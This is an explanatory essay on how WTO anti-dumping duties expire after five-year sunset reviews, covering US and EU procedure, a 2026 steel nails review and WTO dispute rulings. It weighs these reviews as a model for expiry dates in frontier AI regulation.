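# Five-year sunset reviews of anti-dumping duties as a model for time-limited AI rules

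## Anti-dumping duties, and the case for giving AI rules an expiry date

An anti-dumping duty is an extra import duty that a government charges when foreign companies export a product below its normal value, usually its price in their home market, and those sales harm domestic producers of the same product. Since 1995, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules have given every such duty an expiry date. A government that wants to keep the duty longer must first find that the dumping and the harm would probably continue or return without it. Legislators now writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, worry that those rules will be out of date within a few years but remain in force. The WTO's expiry rule is a possible model for them, and it has a long record to examine.

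### Dumping, injury and the link between them

Under the WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, usually called the Anti-Dumping Agreement, exporters dump a product when they sell it abroad for less than the price of the like product in the ordinary course of trade at home. Investigators must compare the two prices at the same level of trade, normally as the goods leave the factory, and for sales made at about the same time.

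Suppose a manufacturer sells a steel valve for 100 at home and for 80 to foreign buyers. British investigators define the dumping margin in *How we carry out a dumping investigation* as the gap between the two prices as a percentage of the export price, which here is 20 divided by 80, or 25 percent. The duty cannot exceed the margin. A 25 percent duty would add 20 to the export price, raising it to 100. If a 10 percent duty would be enough to stop the harm, the agreement encourages but does not require governments to charge only that. Investigators must drop any case with a margin below 2 percent, as they would if the export price were 99 and the margin about 1 percent.

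Normal value is not always a price that anyone has paid. Where home sales are too few to allow a proper comparison, investigators can use the exporter's price in a third country, or build a figure from production costs, overheads and a reasonable profit. For China and other countries that the United States treats as non-market economies, US officials estimate costs from prices in a surrogate country, normally India, as Moore (2004) explains in *Can the US Dump Antidumping?*

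To impose a duty, the authorities must find both dumping and material injury, meaning significant harm to the domestic industry. The agreement lists many factors to consider, including sales, profits, output, market share, productivity, use of capacity, cash flow, jobs, wages and the ability to raise capital, and no single factor is decisive. A threat of injury can be enough, but only if it is clearly foreseen and imminent.

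The authorities must then decide whether the dumped imports caused the injury. If domestic valve makers lost a third of their sales while the cheap imports were arriving, but builders were switching to plastic valves over the same years, the authorities have to examine the switch too, and they must not blame the imports for losses that came from it. In the United States, the Department of Commerce calculates the dumping margin, and the International Trade Commission (ITC), an independent agency, decides on injury and its cause.

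### Who asks, who pays and who benefits

A case normally begins with a written application from the domestic producers the duty would protect. The application must include evidence of dumping, injury and a causal link between them. Its supporters must account for more than half of the output of the producers who take a position on it, and at least a quarter of all domestic output. A government can open a case on its own initiative only in special circumstances.

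Importers pay anti-dumping duties. In the United States, they deposit an estimated duty when the goods arrive, and the Commerce Department calculates the final amount later, as Daniel Ikenson of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, describes in *Shell Games and Fortune Tellers* (2005). An importer who deposited 10 percent but owes 20 gets a bill for the difference, plus interest, months or years afterwards. To avoid that risk, some importers stop buying from exporters covered by an anti-dumping order, which imposes the duty on one product from one country.

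The domestic producers benefit, since their competitors' goods now cost more or stop coming. Ikenson, who wants the system cut back, argues that the costs fall on businesses throughout the economy. Those businesses have a limited role in the procedure. Under the WTO agreement, exporters, importers and domestic producers are interested parties, with rights to see evidence and answer it. The agreement guarantees industrial users and consumer organisations only a chance to supply information about dumping, injury and causation. A carmaker could tell an investigation that imports did not cause the steelmakers' losses, but its own higher steel bill is irrelevant unless national law allows investigators to consider it.

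### Why the duties got an expiry date

Before 1995 the United States, the heaviest user of anti-dumping duties, had no sunset provision. An exporter could escape an order only if Commerce found no dumping in three annual reviews in a row, and a margin of 0.5 percent in any of them was enough to keep the exporter under the order. The ITC, which had made the original finding of injury, had no part in these reviews. Once an order was in place, no one checked whether the domestic industry still needed protection, so the order could continue even after producers had fully recovered.

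Many of these supposedly temporary remedies did last about fifteen years or more. Moore counts 31 US orders from the 1970s still in force in 1994. Ikenson, citing other work by Moore, gives 32 measures from before 1980 still in effect at the end of that year.

Canada, the European Community and Australia already had some form of sunset review, in which a duty ended after a set number of years unless the authorities found that dumping and injury would recur. The negotiators of the Uruguay Round, the trade talks of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO, extended the idea to every member despite some resistance. According to a press report that Moore quotes, the Clinton administration, under pressure from congressional leaders, made preserving the US anti-dumping law its top priority in the last days of the talks.

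The rule they agreed on is Article 11.3 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement, which is part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. It requires a government to end an anti-dumping duty within five years unless the authorities determine, in a review begun before that deadline, that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur without it. Moore takes the wording as a sign that the negotiators expected duties would normally end after five years. Both Moore and Ikenson think US practice has not met that expectation.

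### What frontier AI rules are for

The Center for Data Innovation notes that three US states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models. The laws define these models largely by the computing power used to train them. They usually require the companies that train the models, known as developers, to publish a safety framework, assess each model's dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US laws and bills aim to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also aim to prevent loss of control over the AI itself. The US measures set the threshold for catastrophe at 50 or 100 deaths, or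 more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review with nominees from more than 30 countries, finds that the evidence is robust for some present harms, but that the evidence on risks from future models comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

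That unevenness is why people fear both outdated rules and missing ones. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. The EU already has a rule that critics call outdated. Its threshold for models with "systemic risk", 10^25 computing operations in training, reflects the technology of 2023. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. An outdated threshold can burden models that have become ordinary and miss small ones that are dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom gave the second problem as part of his reason for vetoing an earlier California bill in 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the largest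 models could give the public "a false sense of security". As for missing rules, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the US House by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). To guard against both errors, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends avoiding overregulation for now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers to act later.

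### The argument in five premises

An expiry date is another way to hedge. One form, a bare sunset, ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it, which it can do for any reason. Anti-dumping duties use conditional expiry, in which the measure ends unless the authorities make a specified finding, known as the renewal test. A review clause is weaker than either because it only requires someone to re-examine the rule, which stays in force whatever they conclude.

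Time limits are already part of the AI debate. A bipartisan House draft would have federal law displace state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* makes a general case for sunset clauses in AI law but does not compare them with trade measures. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how a treaty limiting AI development should end, and recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. An advocate of using anti-dumping sunset reviews as the model would need five further premises.

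1. Rules outlast their reasons. The US orders from the 1970s are the example from trade. Frazier's example is a US rule that makes long-haul truckers set out warning triangles beside a stopped truck. A driverless truck has nobody on board to do it, so a company might have to pay someone to ride along for the purpose. If AI changes faster than trucking or steel, its rules should lose their reasons sooner. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, an article in the Network Law Review, takes this furthest: because AI develops in ways that defy prediction, the EU's hope of writing rules that will not age is a fantasy.

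2. Automatic expiry forces a real review. An agency under a review clause can write its report, file it and change nothing. Between 2001 and 2006, by Frazier's account, nine US federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations, some because they had to and some by choice, and very few changes followed. Expiry alters what happens when nobody acts. The rule lapses, so the people who want to keep it have to make their case, and by a known date.

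3. A reviewer can tell whether the harm would return. The renewal test asks for a forecast. In a trade case the reviewer has prices, import volumes and the industry's accounts to base it on, from before the duty and from the years under it. A reviewer of an AI rule would have to judge whether a catastrophe of the kind the rule guards against would become likelier without it. Finke considers something close to this for a treaty: a council of experts that would estimate the likelihood of catastrophic harm over, say, 25 years, with the limits in place and without them.

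4. Those who hold the evidence have reason to supply it. Domestic producers hold their own sales and profit figures, and they want the duty, so they hand them over. Foreign exporters hold the price and cost data, and they have a reason of a harsher sort. If they refuse to cooperate, investigators may decide on the facts available, which can include the domestic industry's own allegations. Baldwin and Moore estimated that US dumping margins in the 1980s were 38 percentage points higher in cases of this kind than in cases that relied only on the exporters' data. In AI the developers hold most of the evidence. They have incentives to keep important information proprietary, as Bengio and colleagues observe, so the review would have to give them a stronger reason to disclose it.

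5. A mistaken lapse can be repaired at bearable cost. If a duty ends and dumping resumes, the domestic industry can apply for a new one. Ikenson would make this quick: end every duty after five years without exception, and let the ITC bring one back within 45 days on a preliminary finding of injury, provided the industry files within a year. In the meantime the producers lose sales and profits, and perhaps some jobs. For an AI rule the premise means that the government could restore the rule before anyone did the kind of damage it was there to prevent.

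An advocate does not need all five for every kind of time limit. Someone who believes only that rules outlast their reasons could be content with a review clause. Someone who also believes that deadlines force people to reconsider rules has a case for a bare sunset, under which legislators can renew a rule on any grounds and no expert has to forecast anything. Conditional expiry requires more, because renewal depends on a finding of fact that the reviewer must have the ability and the evidence to make. If the evidence is too weak to support that finding, the rule ends by default. How much that default matters depends on how much harm a mistaken lapse would do.

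## How a five-year review runs, from notice to decision

Anti-dumping duties expire by default, and Article 11 of the WTO Anti-Dumping Agreement sets the terms on which a government can keep one. The article leaves national law to decide who must support keeping a duty, how soon and with how much evidence, and the United States and the European Union have different rules on these points.

### Article 11, clause by clause

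Under Article 11.1, a duty may stay in force only as long as, and to the extent, necessary to counteract dumping that is causing injury. Article 11.2 allows a review before the five years are up. Once a reasonable period has passed, an exporter, importer or domestic producer can request one by providing positive information that it is needed, and the authorities can also start one themselves. If they conclude that the duty is no longer warranted, they must end it immediately; otherwise it continues. In the American version of this review, the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* puts the burden of persuading the ITC on whoever wants the order revoked.

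Article 11.3, the five-year rule, applies "notwithstanding" those two paragraphs. It reverses the default, so the government has to stop charging exporters after five years even if they do nothing.

The exception has several conditions. The authorities must "determine" something, so a government cannot renew a duty merely because producers want it to. They must open the review before the five years are up, either on their own initiative or at the request of the domestic industry or someone acting for it. A request must be "duly substantiated" and made within a reasonable time before the deadline. Exporters and importers cannot request this kind of review, but they hardly need to, since they gain if the duty expires.

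To keep the duty, the authorities must find that both dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur without it. (The renewal test governs how probable "likely" has to be.) The duty must end if the foreign valve makers would resume dumping but the domestic producers have grown strong enough to withstand it. It must also end if the domestic producers are still fragile but the foreign firms would now charge a fair price.

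Under the last sentence of Article 11.3, the duty may remain in force until the review is over. Otherwise, a duty could lapse during a review that would have justified extending it, and exporters would gain by dragging out the proceedings. The rule also means that domestic producers lose nothing from delay. To limit delay, Article 11.4 requires authorities to work expeditiously and normally finish within 12 months, but it sets no penalty for finishing late.

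A footnote covers countries that, like the United States, calculate the final duty after the goods have arrived. If the latest calculation shows that an exporter owes nothing, that result does not by itself oblige the government to end the duty. The exporter may have stopped dumping only because of the duty, so a zero margin while it is in force does not show what would happen without it.

### The US procedure

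In the United States, Commerce must open a review of every order, even if nobody requests one, by publishing a notice at least 30 days before the order's fifth anniversary. On 1 May 2026, one notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, opened reviews of fourteen orders. The orders covered nails, line pipe, steel grating and a violet pigment, and four of them were anti-subsidy orders, which follow the same timetable.

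Commerce first checks whether anyone on the domestic side still wants the order. A domestic party has 15 days to file a notice that it intends to take part. If none does, Commerce revokes the order without further review, within a statutory limit of 90 days from the opening notice. Exporters don't have to argue for revocation, nor do officials have to decide that the industry has recovered.

Avoiding automatic expiry takes little effort. Under the eCFR's *Sunset reviews under section 751(c) of the Act*, the federal rules for Commerce's part of the process, the notice of intent consists mainly of names, contact details, the product and country concerned, and any ties the producer has to foreign exporters or to importing. The domestic party makes its arguments in a fuller response, due on day 30, which must explain what it thinks would happen without the order and give supporting facts and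 reasons. American law therefore does require supporters of a duty to come forward by a known date, as advocates of automatic expiry assume, but one willing company is normally enough to prevent it.

Exporters must meet a higher standard. Commerce normally treats their response as adequate only if it receives complete submissions from companies that together account for more than half of the country's exports of the product to the United States, averaged over five years. Each company must report the volume and value of its exports for each of those years, along with its dumping margins from the original investigation and every later review. If the responding companies fall short of that share, Commerce normally runs an expedited review and decides on the facts available.

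An exporter can also opt out of Commerce's half of the review and take part only in the ITC's. To do so, it must sign a statement that it is likely to dump if the order ends, and Commerce must then reach the same conclusion about that exporter. Commerce decides only whether dumping would continue or recur, and the ITC decides only whether injury would. A negative answer from either agency ends the order, so an exporter with no hope of winning on dumping can concede that point and still win on injury.

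The ITC makes its own choice between a full and an expedited review. According to its guide, *Understanding Five-Year (Sunset) Reviews*, the commissioners generally vote about 95 days after the review starts on whether the responses show enough interest on both sides. If the responses do, or if other circumstances justify it, the ITC conducts a full review, with a public hearing and questionnaires. An expedited review has neither, and the commissioners rely on their earlier findings, the responses already on file, public data gathered by their staff, and information from Commerce.

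In April this year, the ITC chose the longer, full review for prestressed concrete steel wire strand, the cable that builders use to strengthen concrete. It decided that the responses it had received on strand from 15 countries warranted a full review, according to SteelOrbis' *US schedules full sunset reviews on PC strand from 15 countries* (2026).

Even a full review at Commerce is narrower than the investigation that produced the order. Commerce will use a dumping margin other than those it has already published only in "the most extraordinary circumstances." It normally checks the facts behind its decision only in a full review, and only if it has preliminarily found that dumping is unlikely to return without relying on margins from earlier proceedings. Evidence for ending an order therefore gets more scrutiny than evidence for keeping it. This is partly reasonable, because the evidence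 for keeping an order usually comes from proceedings in which Commerce has already examined the exporters' figures. But because Commerce reuses published margins, an old margin can support a new renewal without anyone recalculating it.

### Steel nails from five countries

One of the reviews Commerce opened on 1 May 2026 covered steel nails from South Korea, Malaysia, Oman, Taiwan and Vietnam. The United States had imposed anti-dumping orders on all five in July 2015, along with an anti-subsidy order on Vietnam, and had renewed them once. The table compares the main US deadlines with what happened.

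| Step | Deadline, in days from the opening notice | Steel nails, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic party says that it will take part | 15 | 15 May |
| Both sides file full responses | 30 | 1 June |
| Commerce revokes the order if no domestic party has responded | 90 | Did not arise |
| The ITC chooses a full or expedited review | About 95 | 4 August |
| Commerce decides on dumping | 120 if expedited, 240 if full | 31 August |
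| The ITC decides on injury | 150 if expedited, 360 if full | 20 November |

A single American producer, Mid Continent Steel & Wire, kept the anti-dumping orders in force at the first step by filing its notice on the last permitted day and its full responses two weeks later. No exporter from any of the five countries filed a full response with the Department of Commerce, so the department expedited its part of the review. It concluded in *Certain Steel Nails from the Republic of Korea, Malaysia* (2026) that dumping would be likely to continue or recur from every country. The maximum margins it expected ranged from 2.24 percent for Taiwan to 323.99 percent for Vietnam.

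At the ITC, all five commissioners who voted on 4 August found the domestic response adequate and the foreign response inadequate, and they chose an expedited review, which has no hearing. On 20 November the ITC found by a vote of six to zero that injury would be likely to continue or recur (USITC 2026), and the orders stayed in place. Three of the six commissioners had joined since August and had no part in the decision to expedite.

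The case casts doubt on the idea that an expiry date produces a real re-examination. The deadline did lead to a decision, with findings on both dumping and injury, but the agencies held no hearing, sent out no questionnaires and did not get the exporters' side. They had also expedited most of the first review of the same orders. The exporters stayed out even though they faced a decision on the facts available. This is only one product, and the strand case shows that the ITC does hold full reviews when enough companies take part. Still, the depth of a review depends heavily on whether those who would gain from expiry think it is worth participating.

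The ITC's decision came 203 days after the opening notice, compared with the usual 150 for an expedited review. The agency gave no reason in its announcement, but the statute allows more time in two situations. Either agency can take up to 90 extra days if a case is extraordinarily complicated, for example because it has many firms or issues. And when the ITC groups several orders, its deadline becomes 120 days after Commerce publishes its last result in the group. Commerce published its findings on dumped nails on 3 September, which under that rule would have given the ITC until at least 1 January 2027.

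The same rule probably explains why the first nails review took so long. It opened on 1 June 2020, and the ITC chose to expedite it that September, according to the USITC's *Steel Nails from Korea, Malaysia, Oman, Taiwan, and Vietnam*. Commerce published most of its results in October, but the one for Oman only at the end of January 2021. The ITC then waited until 18 May to decide on all five countries (USITC 2021), almost a year after the review began, and importers remained subject to the orders throughout.

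### How the EU does it

The EU starts from the same text but requires more of producers at the start. Under Article 11 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/1036 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the EU's main anti-dumping law, the European Commission publishes a notice during the duty's final year that it is about to expire. Producers who want to keep the duty must request a review at least three months before it expires, with sufficient evidence that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur. They can, for example, show that dumping and injury are continuing, that the industry has recovered only because of the duty, or that conditions in the exporters' market indicate further injurious dumping is likely. The Commission can open a review without a request, but does not do so automatically for every duty.

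A current example is the duty on iron and steel fasteners from China, which the EU imposed in February 2022. The European Commission's *Notice of the impending expiry of certain anti-dumping measures* (2026), published in May, gave 18 February 2027 as the date the duty would end unless a review began first. Producers had until mid-November to submit a request with evidence. An American producer in the same position would have had to file only a short notice of intent to get a review under way, and could have waited another two weeks to submit its evidence.

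The European Commission examines both dumping and injury, which the United States divides between two agencies. It then weighs the wider interest of the Union, which includes importers, industrial users and consumers as well as producers. The Commission cannot use the Union interest to renew a duty that fails the test on dumping or injury, but it can let a duty expire, even if dumping and injury would probably return, when keeping it would clearly be against that interest. A carmaker can therefore ask the Commission to consider its higher steel costs, which are irrelevant under the WTO agreement alone. Industrial users and consumer groups can file responses in an American review too, but the outcome depends only on the findings about dumping and injury to domestic producers.

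EU reviews should normally take 12 months and must finish within 15. If the Commission misses the 15-month limit, the duty ends in an expiry review but stays unchanged in an interim review, the EU's version of the review that parties can request under Article 11.2. The drafters thus applied Article 11's two opposite defaults to missed deadlines.

If an expiry review ends a duty, importers can ask national customs authorities to repay what they have paid since the review opened, though without interest. If the duty is renewed, they get no refund for that period.

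### When the next five years begin

The length of a review can also affect when a renewed duty expires. Under Article 11.3, a new duty's five-year term runs from the day it is imposed, and a renewed duty's next five years run from "the date of the most recent review". But a review can last a year or more, and the article does not specify whether this means the date it opened or the date it closed, so governments have to decide.

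Most of the 21 jurisdictions that have imposed more than fifty anti-dumping duties count the next five years from the close of the previous review, according to *How Long are Five Years?*, a 2026 article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*. The EU regulation makes this explicit by adding the word "conclusion". The US statute counts from the publication of the decision to continue the order. Canada counts from the most recently completed review, according to guidance for exporters from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration.

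The paper also argues that this practice is unlawful. Article 11.3 says that duties "shall" end within five years, and it allows a duty to outlast that limit only "pending" the outcome of a review. On this reading, the exception covers only the review period. If the authorities renew the duty, they must count the new five-year term from the day the old one would have expired, so the months spent on the review count toward the new term. If that is right, most anti-dumping duties now in force worldwide violate the agreement.

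The governments can point to the text to defend counting the five years from the close of the most recent review. The agreement names that review as a new starting point, and if the negotiators had meant the day the previous term expired, they could have said so more directly. But under the governments' reading, the longer a review takes, the later the next deadline falls. This rewards delay and fits poorly with the principle in Article 11.1 that a duty should last no longer than necessary. The wording seems open enough to support either side, so the text alone is not enough to support the charge that most duties are illegal.

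Whoever is right about the law, the practice lengthens duties. The American timetable almost guarantees an overrun, because Commerce need not open a review until 30 days before the five-year anniversary, and a full review can take 360 days. An order can easily run for nearly six years before the review is decided. The next five years then start from that decision, so the delays accumulate.

The first five years of the nails orders ended on 13 July 2020, while the review was still under way. The renewal took effect only on 22 June 2021, and the Department of Commerce's *Certain Steel Nails From the Republic of Korea, Malaysia* (2021) counts the second term from that date. By the American count, the next review therefore opened on time, on 1 May 2026. On the stricter reading, the second term ended in July 2025, and the orders should have lapsed more than nine months before that review began.

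The third term will begin when Commerce publishes its notice of continuation, which it normally does soon after the ITC's decision appears in the Federal Register. If Commerce publishes the notice around the end of 2026, the term will run until around the end of 2031, whereas three terms of exactly five years would have ended in July 2030.

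## The renewal test: would dumping and injury continue or recur?

Officials who impose an anti-dumping duty mostly judge past events. To renew it five years later, officials must forecast what exporters would charge and how domestic producers would fare without the duty, while it is still affecting both.

Suppose a 25 percent duty on the steel valve in the earlier example has been in place for five years. The foreign manufacturer now charges 100 both at home and abroad, and valve makers in the importing country are profitable. The government could not impose a new duty on those facts, because there is neither dumping nor injury. But it could renew the existing duty if it found that, without it, the manufacturer would probably go back to charging 80 abroad and the importing country's valve makers would probably lose business again.

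An original investigation can also involve a forecast, since a threat of injury is enough to justify a duty. But in that case officials extend a trend they can observe in imports not yet subject to a duty. In a review, they also have to subtract the effects of the existing duty.

Japan, Argentina and Mexico each complained to the WTO about how the United States makes this forecast. Panels first decide WTO disputes, and at the time the Appellate Body heard appeals on points of law. It ruled on the three cases between 2003 and 2005.

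### What "likely" requires

The Japanese case, DS244, concerned corrosion-resistant steel. The United States had imposed a duty of 36.41 percent on it in 1993 and renewed the order in 2000. In its report on the dispute, *United States* (2003), the WTO's Appellate Body examined Article 11.3 almost word by word.

The WTO Appellate Body concluded from the words "review" and "determine" that authorities must actively gather information, examine it and reach a reasoned conclusion, and may not assume that dumping will return. It read "likely" as "probable", so evidence that dumping is merely possible or plausible is not enough. It attached no percentage to "likely".

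The agreement prescribes no method for the forecast and lists no factors that authorities must consider. They need not calculate a new dumping margin, but if they rely on an old one, they must have calculated it lawfully. Japan said that Commerce had not. It accused the department of "zeroing", which means counting the amounts by which some sales fall below normal value and ignoring the amounts by which others exceed it. A manufacturer with a normal value of 100 that sells one valve for 80 and another for 120 has not dumped on average. Zeroing counts the shortfall of 20 on the first valve but ignores the excess of 20 on the second, which produces a margin of 10 percent on total sales of 200. The Appellate Body agreed that a renewal could not properly be based on an unlawful margin, but it lacked the facts to decide whether Commerce had used one.

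Japan lost on the forecast itself. Commerce had found dumping margins of 12.51 percent for Nippon Steel in 1996–97 and 2.47 percent the following year, when Kawasaki Steel's margin was 1.61 percent. Nippon argued that the decline suggested dumping would not continue. Commerce replied that companies still dumping under an order would probably go on dumping without one, and that imports had stayed well below their earlier level. The WTO Appellate Body found the inference reasonable because both facts supported it and the latest margin was recent.

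The margins in that case were small. Kawasaki's was 1.61 percent, which would have been too low to start a duty. It still helped keep one in place, because Commerce counted any margin above 0.5 percent in a sunset review as continued dumping.

In *United States*, their commentary on the case, the lawyer Howse and the economist Staiger argue that the Appellate Body let Commerce skip two questions that any real forecast depends on: what conditions led the companies to dump, and whether those conditions have changed. If a steelmaker dumped because it had built too much capacity, a reviewer should find out whether it still has too much. If an exchange rate had opened a gap between home and export prices, the reviewer should check the current rate. They think Article 11.3 implicitly requires this analysis, even though a government can impose the original duty without explaining why anyone dumped.

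Howse and Staiger also distrust dumping margins measured while an order is in force, because American importers must pay the deposit first and can get it back only later. The valve manufacturer, for example, faces a 25 percent duty. If it keeps charging 80, the importer pays 100 including the deposit. To get a zero margin, it must charge 100 for a year, during which the importer pays 125. A company that cares mostly about this year's profits may prefer to keep dumping even if its original reason for dumping has gone, but it might stop if the order ended. Howse and Staiger take this argument from the economists Blonigen and Park, who found that most firms under US orders did not reduce their margins through the annual reviews and that a significant share increased them.

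The argument works best for impatient firms. In Blonigen and Park's fuller model, firms that care more about future profits use the annual reviews to lower their duties. Nippon, whose rate fell from 36.41 percent to 2.47 percent, looks more like one of those firms, so the perverse incentive may not explain why it was still dumping. The objection that nobody asked why it had dumped in the first place still applies.

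Another objection is that the Appellate Body allowed Commerce to make a single forecast for all the exporters under an order. Howse and Staiger compare this to a prison that releases everyone early or no one, depending on how the inmates behave as a group. A steelmaker that closes a mill to stop dumping bears the whole cost, but if its competitors keep their mills open, the closure only slightly improves the chance that the order will end.

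### The 1998 policy bulletin

In April 1998, before its first sunset reviews, Commerce explained its method in the Sunset Policy Bulletin. It would normally find future dumping likely in three situations and unlikely in one.

| What happened under the order | Commerce's normal finding | Inference about the exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Dumping continued above 0.5 percent | Likely | It dumps even with a duty in place |
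| Imports stopped | Likely | It cannot sell without dumping |
| Dumping stopped and imports fell significantly | Likely | It must dump to sell as much as before |
| Dumping stopped and imports held steady or rose | Not likely | It can compete at a fair price |

The valve manufacturer has few ways to reach the last row. If it keeps charging 80, it is still dumping. If it raises its price to 90, its margin falls from 25 percent to about 11, but Commerce said that declining margins alone would normally not be enough. If it leaves the American market, its imports stop, and if it charges 100 and loses many of its customers, its imports fall. It reaches the last row only if Americans buy as many of its valves at 100 as they did at 80, which could happen if the market grew or its rivals also raised their prices. But buyers usually buy less when a price rises, and the duty is meant to raise the price.

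Commerce would consider other evidence, such as exchange rates, production capacity or changes in technology, only if a party showed "good cause". According to Japan, Commerce had considered such requests in 15 reviews and accepted five, of which only two concerned anti-dumping duties. The other three concerned agreements that exporters had made to avoid duties. The United States answered that in most reviews nobody had asked Commerce to consider such evidence.

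The Appellate Body was more critical of the bulletin's logic than of the Japanese steel decision. It thought continued dumping might support a presumption of future dumping, particularly if the margins and volumes were significant. It was more doubtful about the two situations in which dumping had already stopped. Imports can stop or shrink because competition has changed or because an exporter has changed its strategy, so the authorities would have to find out why in each case. But the word "normally" in the bulletin left it unclear whether Commerce could depart from its approach, and the panel had not established how Commerce used the bulletin in practice. The Appellate Body therefore declined to rule on whether the bulletin was lawful.

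Argentina and Mexico tried again with more evidence. All 232 determinations on record by then had gone against the exporters. Both panels concluded that Commerce treated its three situations as conclusive, and the Appellate Body overturned both findings. In the Argentine case, it faulted the panel for relying on statistics without checking whether Commerce had disregarded stronger contrary evidence. The panel in the Mexican case analyzed 21 individual decisions, but the Appellate Body held that this analysis still did not prove that Commerce treated the situations as conclusive.

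Grossman and Wauters (2008), in their review of the Argentine ruling, object that the record matched Argentina's claim 100 percent of the time, while statisticians are usually content with 95 or 99. The comparison is loose, because a confidence level is not a rate of agreement. A perfect record would also result if exporters hardly ever submitted evidence, and Commerce had expedited 206 of the 232 reviews. Bown and Wauters (2008), in a companion article on the Mexican case, respond that those 206 decisions depended on rules about silent exporters that the Appellate Body had itself found unlawful. They argue that it therefore made little sense to demand that the panel search the decisions for properly weighed evidence.

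After the three rulings, a government could challenge a particular renewal but had little prospect of overturning the method behind it. To do so, it would have needed cases in which Commerce rejected an exporter's convincing evidence because of the bulletin. Given the record, few exporters had much reason to offer such evidence.

### Silent exporters and the injury factors

The rules on silent exporters were at issue in the Argentine case, DS268, about steel pipe for oil wells. As the Appellate Body recounts in the WTO's *United States* (2004), Siderca, the only Argentine exporter that had taken part in the original investigation, received a duty of 1.36 percent in 1995. The WTO's 2 percent floor would have ruled out that duty, but the investigation had begun before the WTO agreement took effect. Siderca stopped shipping the pipe to the United States. Commerce opened four annual reviews and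 dropped them because there were no shipments to examine. In the sunset review, Commerce nevertheless concluded that dumping had continued throughout the life of the order and would continue if the order ended.

US law at the time required Commerce to find future dumping likely for any exporter that waived its right to take part, and Commerce's regulations treated failure to file a complete response as a waiver. Bown and Wauters report that the Appellate Body found this broke Article 11.3, because the authorities would be relying on an assumption where the agreement requires evidence. Commerce now requires exporters that opt out to sign a statement, which at least gives it an admission to rely on.

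Staying silent in a review still puts an exporter at a serious disadvantage, as the steel nails review showed, and no ruling could fully change this. Exporters usually have the best evidence of their own future prices, as the Appellate Body acknowledged in the Japanese case, and without it a reviewer has little on which to base a forecast. The reviewer still lacks that evidence even though the ruling stops a government from counting silence as proof.

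Argentina also argued that the ITC should have followed the rules for an original injury finding, which require investigators to consider all the factors listed in the agreement. The Appellate Body disagreed. It held that injury means the same thing in an original investigation and a sunset review, but that the steps prescribed for determining present injury do not automatically apply to a forecast of future injury. Authorities must still examine positive evidence objectively, which in a particular case may require them to consider some of the listed factors. They may also assess imports from several countries together, as the ITC had done with pipe from Argentina, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Mexico, without meeting the conditions that apply in an original investigation.

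Grossman and Wauters, an economist and a trade lawyer, think the ruling misreads both the text and the purpose of the agreement. The footnote that defines injury for the whole agreement also requires governments to interpret the word in line with the article that lists the factors. They are not persuaded that a forecast is a different exercise, because an original finding of threatened injury is also a forecast, and investigators must consider the list there. If anything, they say, the test should be stricter at renewal, because continuing a duty is by then an exception to the rule that it expires.

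They also say that a good forecast would need a model of the industry that explains why the exporters had dumped. The model could be a set of equations or, if data and time are short, a consistent account of how the firms compete. The reviewer would then update it for changes in capacity, demand and exchange rates, remove the duty from it, and work out what prices the exporters would choose. A list of factors that Canada proposed in WTO negotiations would have required much of the same information, including likely import volumes and prices, the recent performance of both industries, and whether other countries had imposed duties on similar products.

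When the exporters first dumped, they could not be sure that anyone would complain or that investigators would call their pricing dumping. By the time of a review, they almost always know. Grossman and Wauters compare them to a thief on parole, who may be no more honest than before but knows that the police are watching. Other things being equal, an exporter should therefore be less likely to dump after an order ends than it was before the order began. How much less likely depends on how quickly the domestic producers could win a new case and whether they could afford to bring one.

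Grossman and Wauters conclude that the Appellate Body has left sunset reviews with "no teeth". Like Bown and Wauters, they doubt that anti-dumping duties have a sound economic purpose, which may make them readier to see duties end. But their complaint does not depend on that doubt, because someone who thinks the duties are useful would also want to know which ones still have any effect.

### A zero margin and a forecast of 21.70 percent

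The Mexican case, DS282, concerned the same kind of pipe. In 1995 Commerce set a duty of 23.79 percent for TAMSA, the largest Mexican producer, and later corrected it to 21.70 percent. Bown and Wauters write that TAMSA stopped exporting to the United States and received a dumping margin of zero in the annual reviews. They also mention a decline in imports, which fits a zero margin better, since Siderca shipped nothing and got no margin at all. In the sunset review, Commerce found that without the order TAMSA would be likely to dump at 21.70 percent, the corrected rate from the original investigation.

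TAMSA had stopped dumping, which was the purpose of the order, but it was also selling less. Commerce took this as a sign that TAMSA could not sell at a fair price. Despite the zero margins, Commerce returned to the only rate that dated from before the duty for its forecast.

The old rate is a reasonable place to start a forecast, because it describes how TAMSA behaved the last time it sold pipe in the United States without a duty. That is closer to the situation a reviewer must imagine than anything TAMSA did under the order. Bown and Wauters themselves say, for this reason, that newer data are not necessarily more relevant. But the reviewer would then have to ask whether the circumstances behind the old rate had changed. The panel found that Commerce had relied entirely on the fall in imports and had not considered the margins from the annual reviews, how it had arrived at the original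 rate, or whether changes in the underlying financial situation made dumping less likely. That breached Article 11.3, and the United States did not appeal. The requirement of a reasoned conclusion therefore had some force against an individual decision, even though the bulletin survived.

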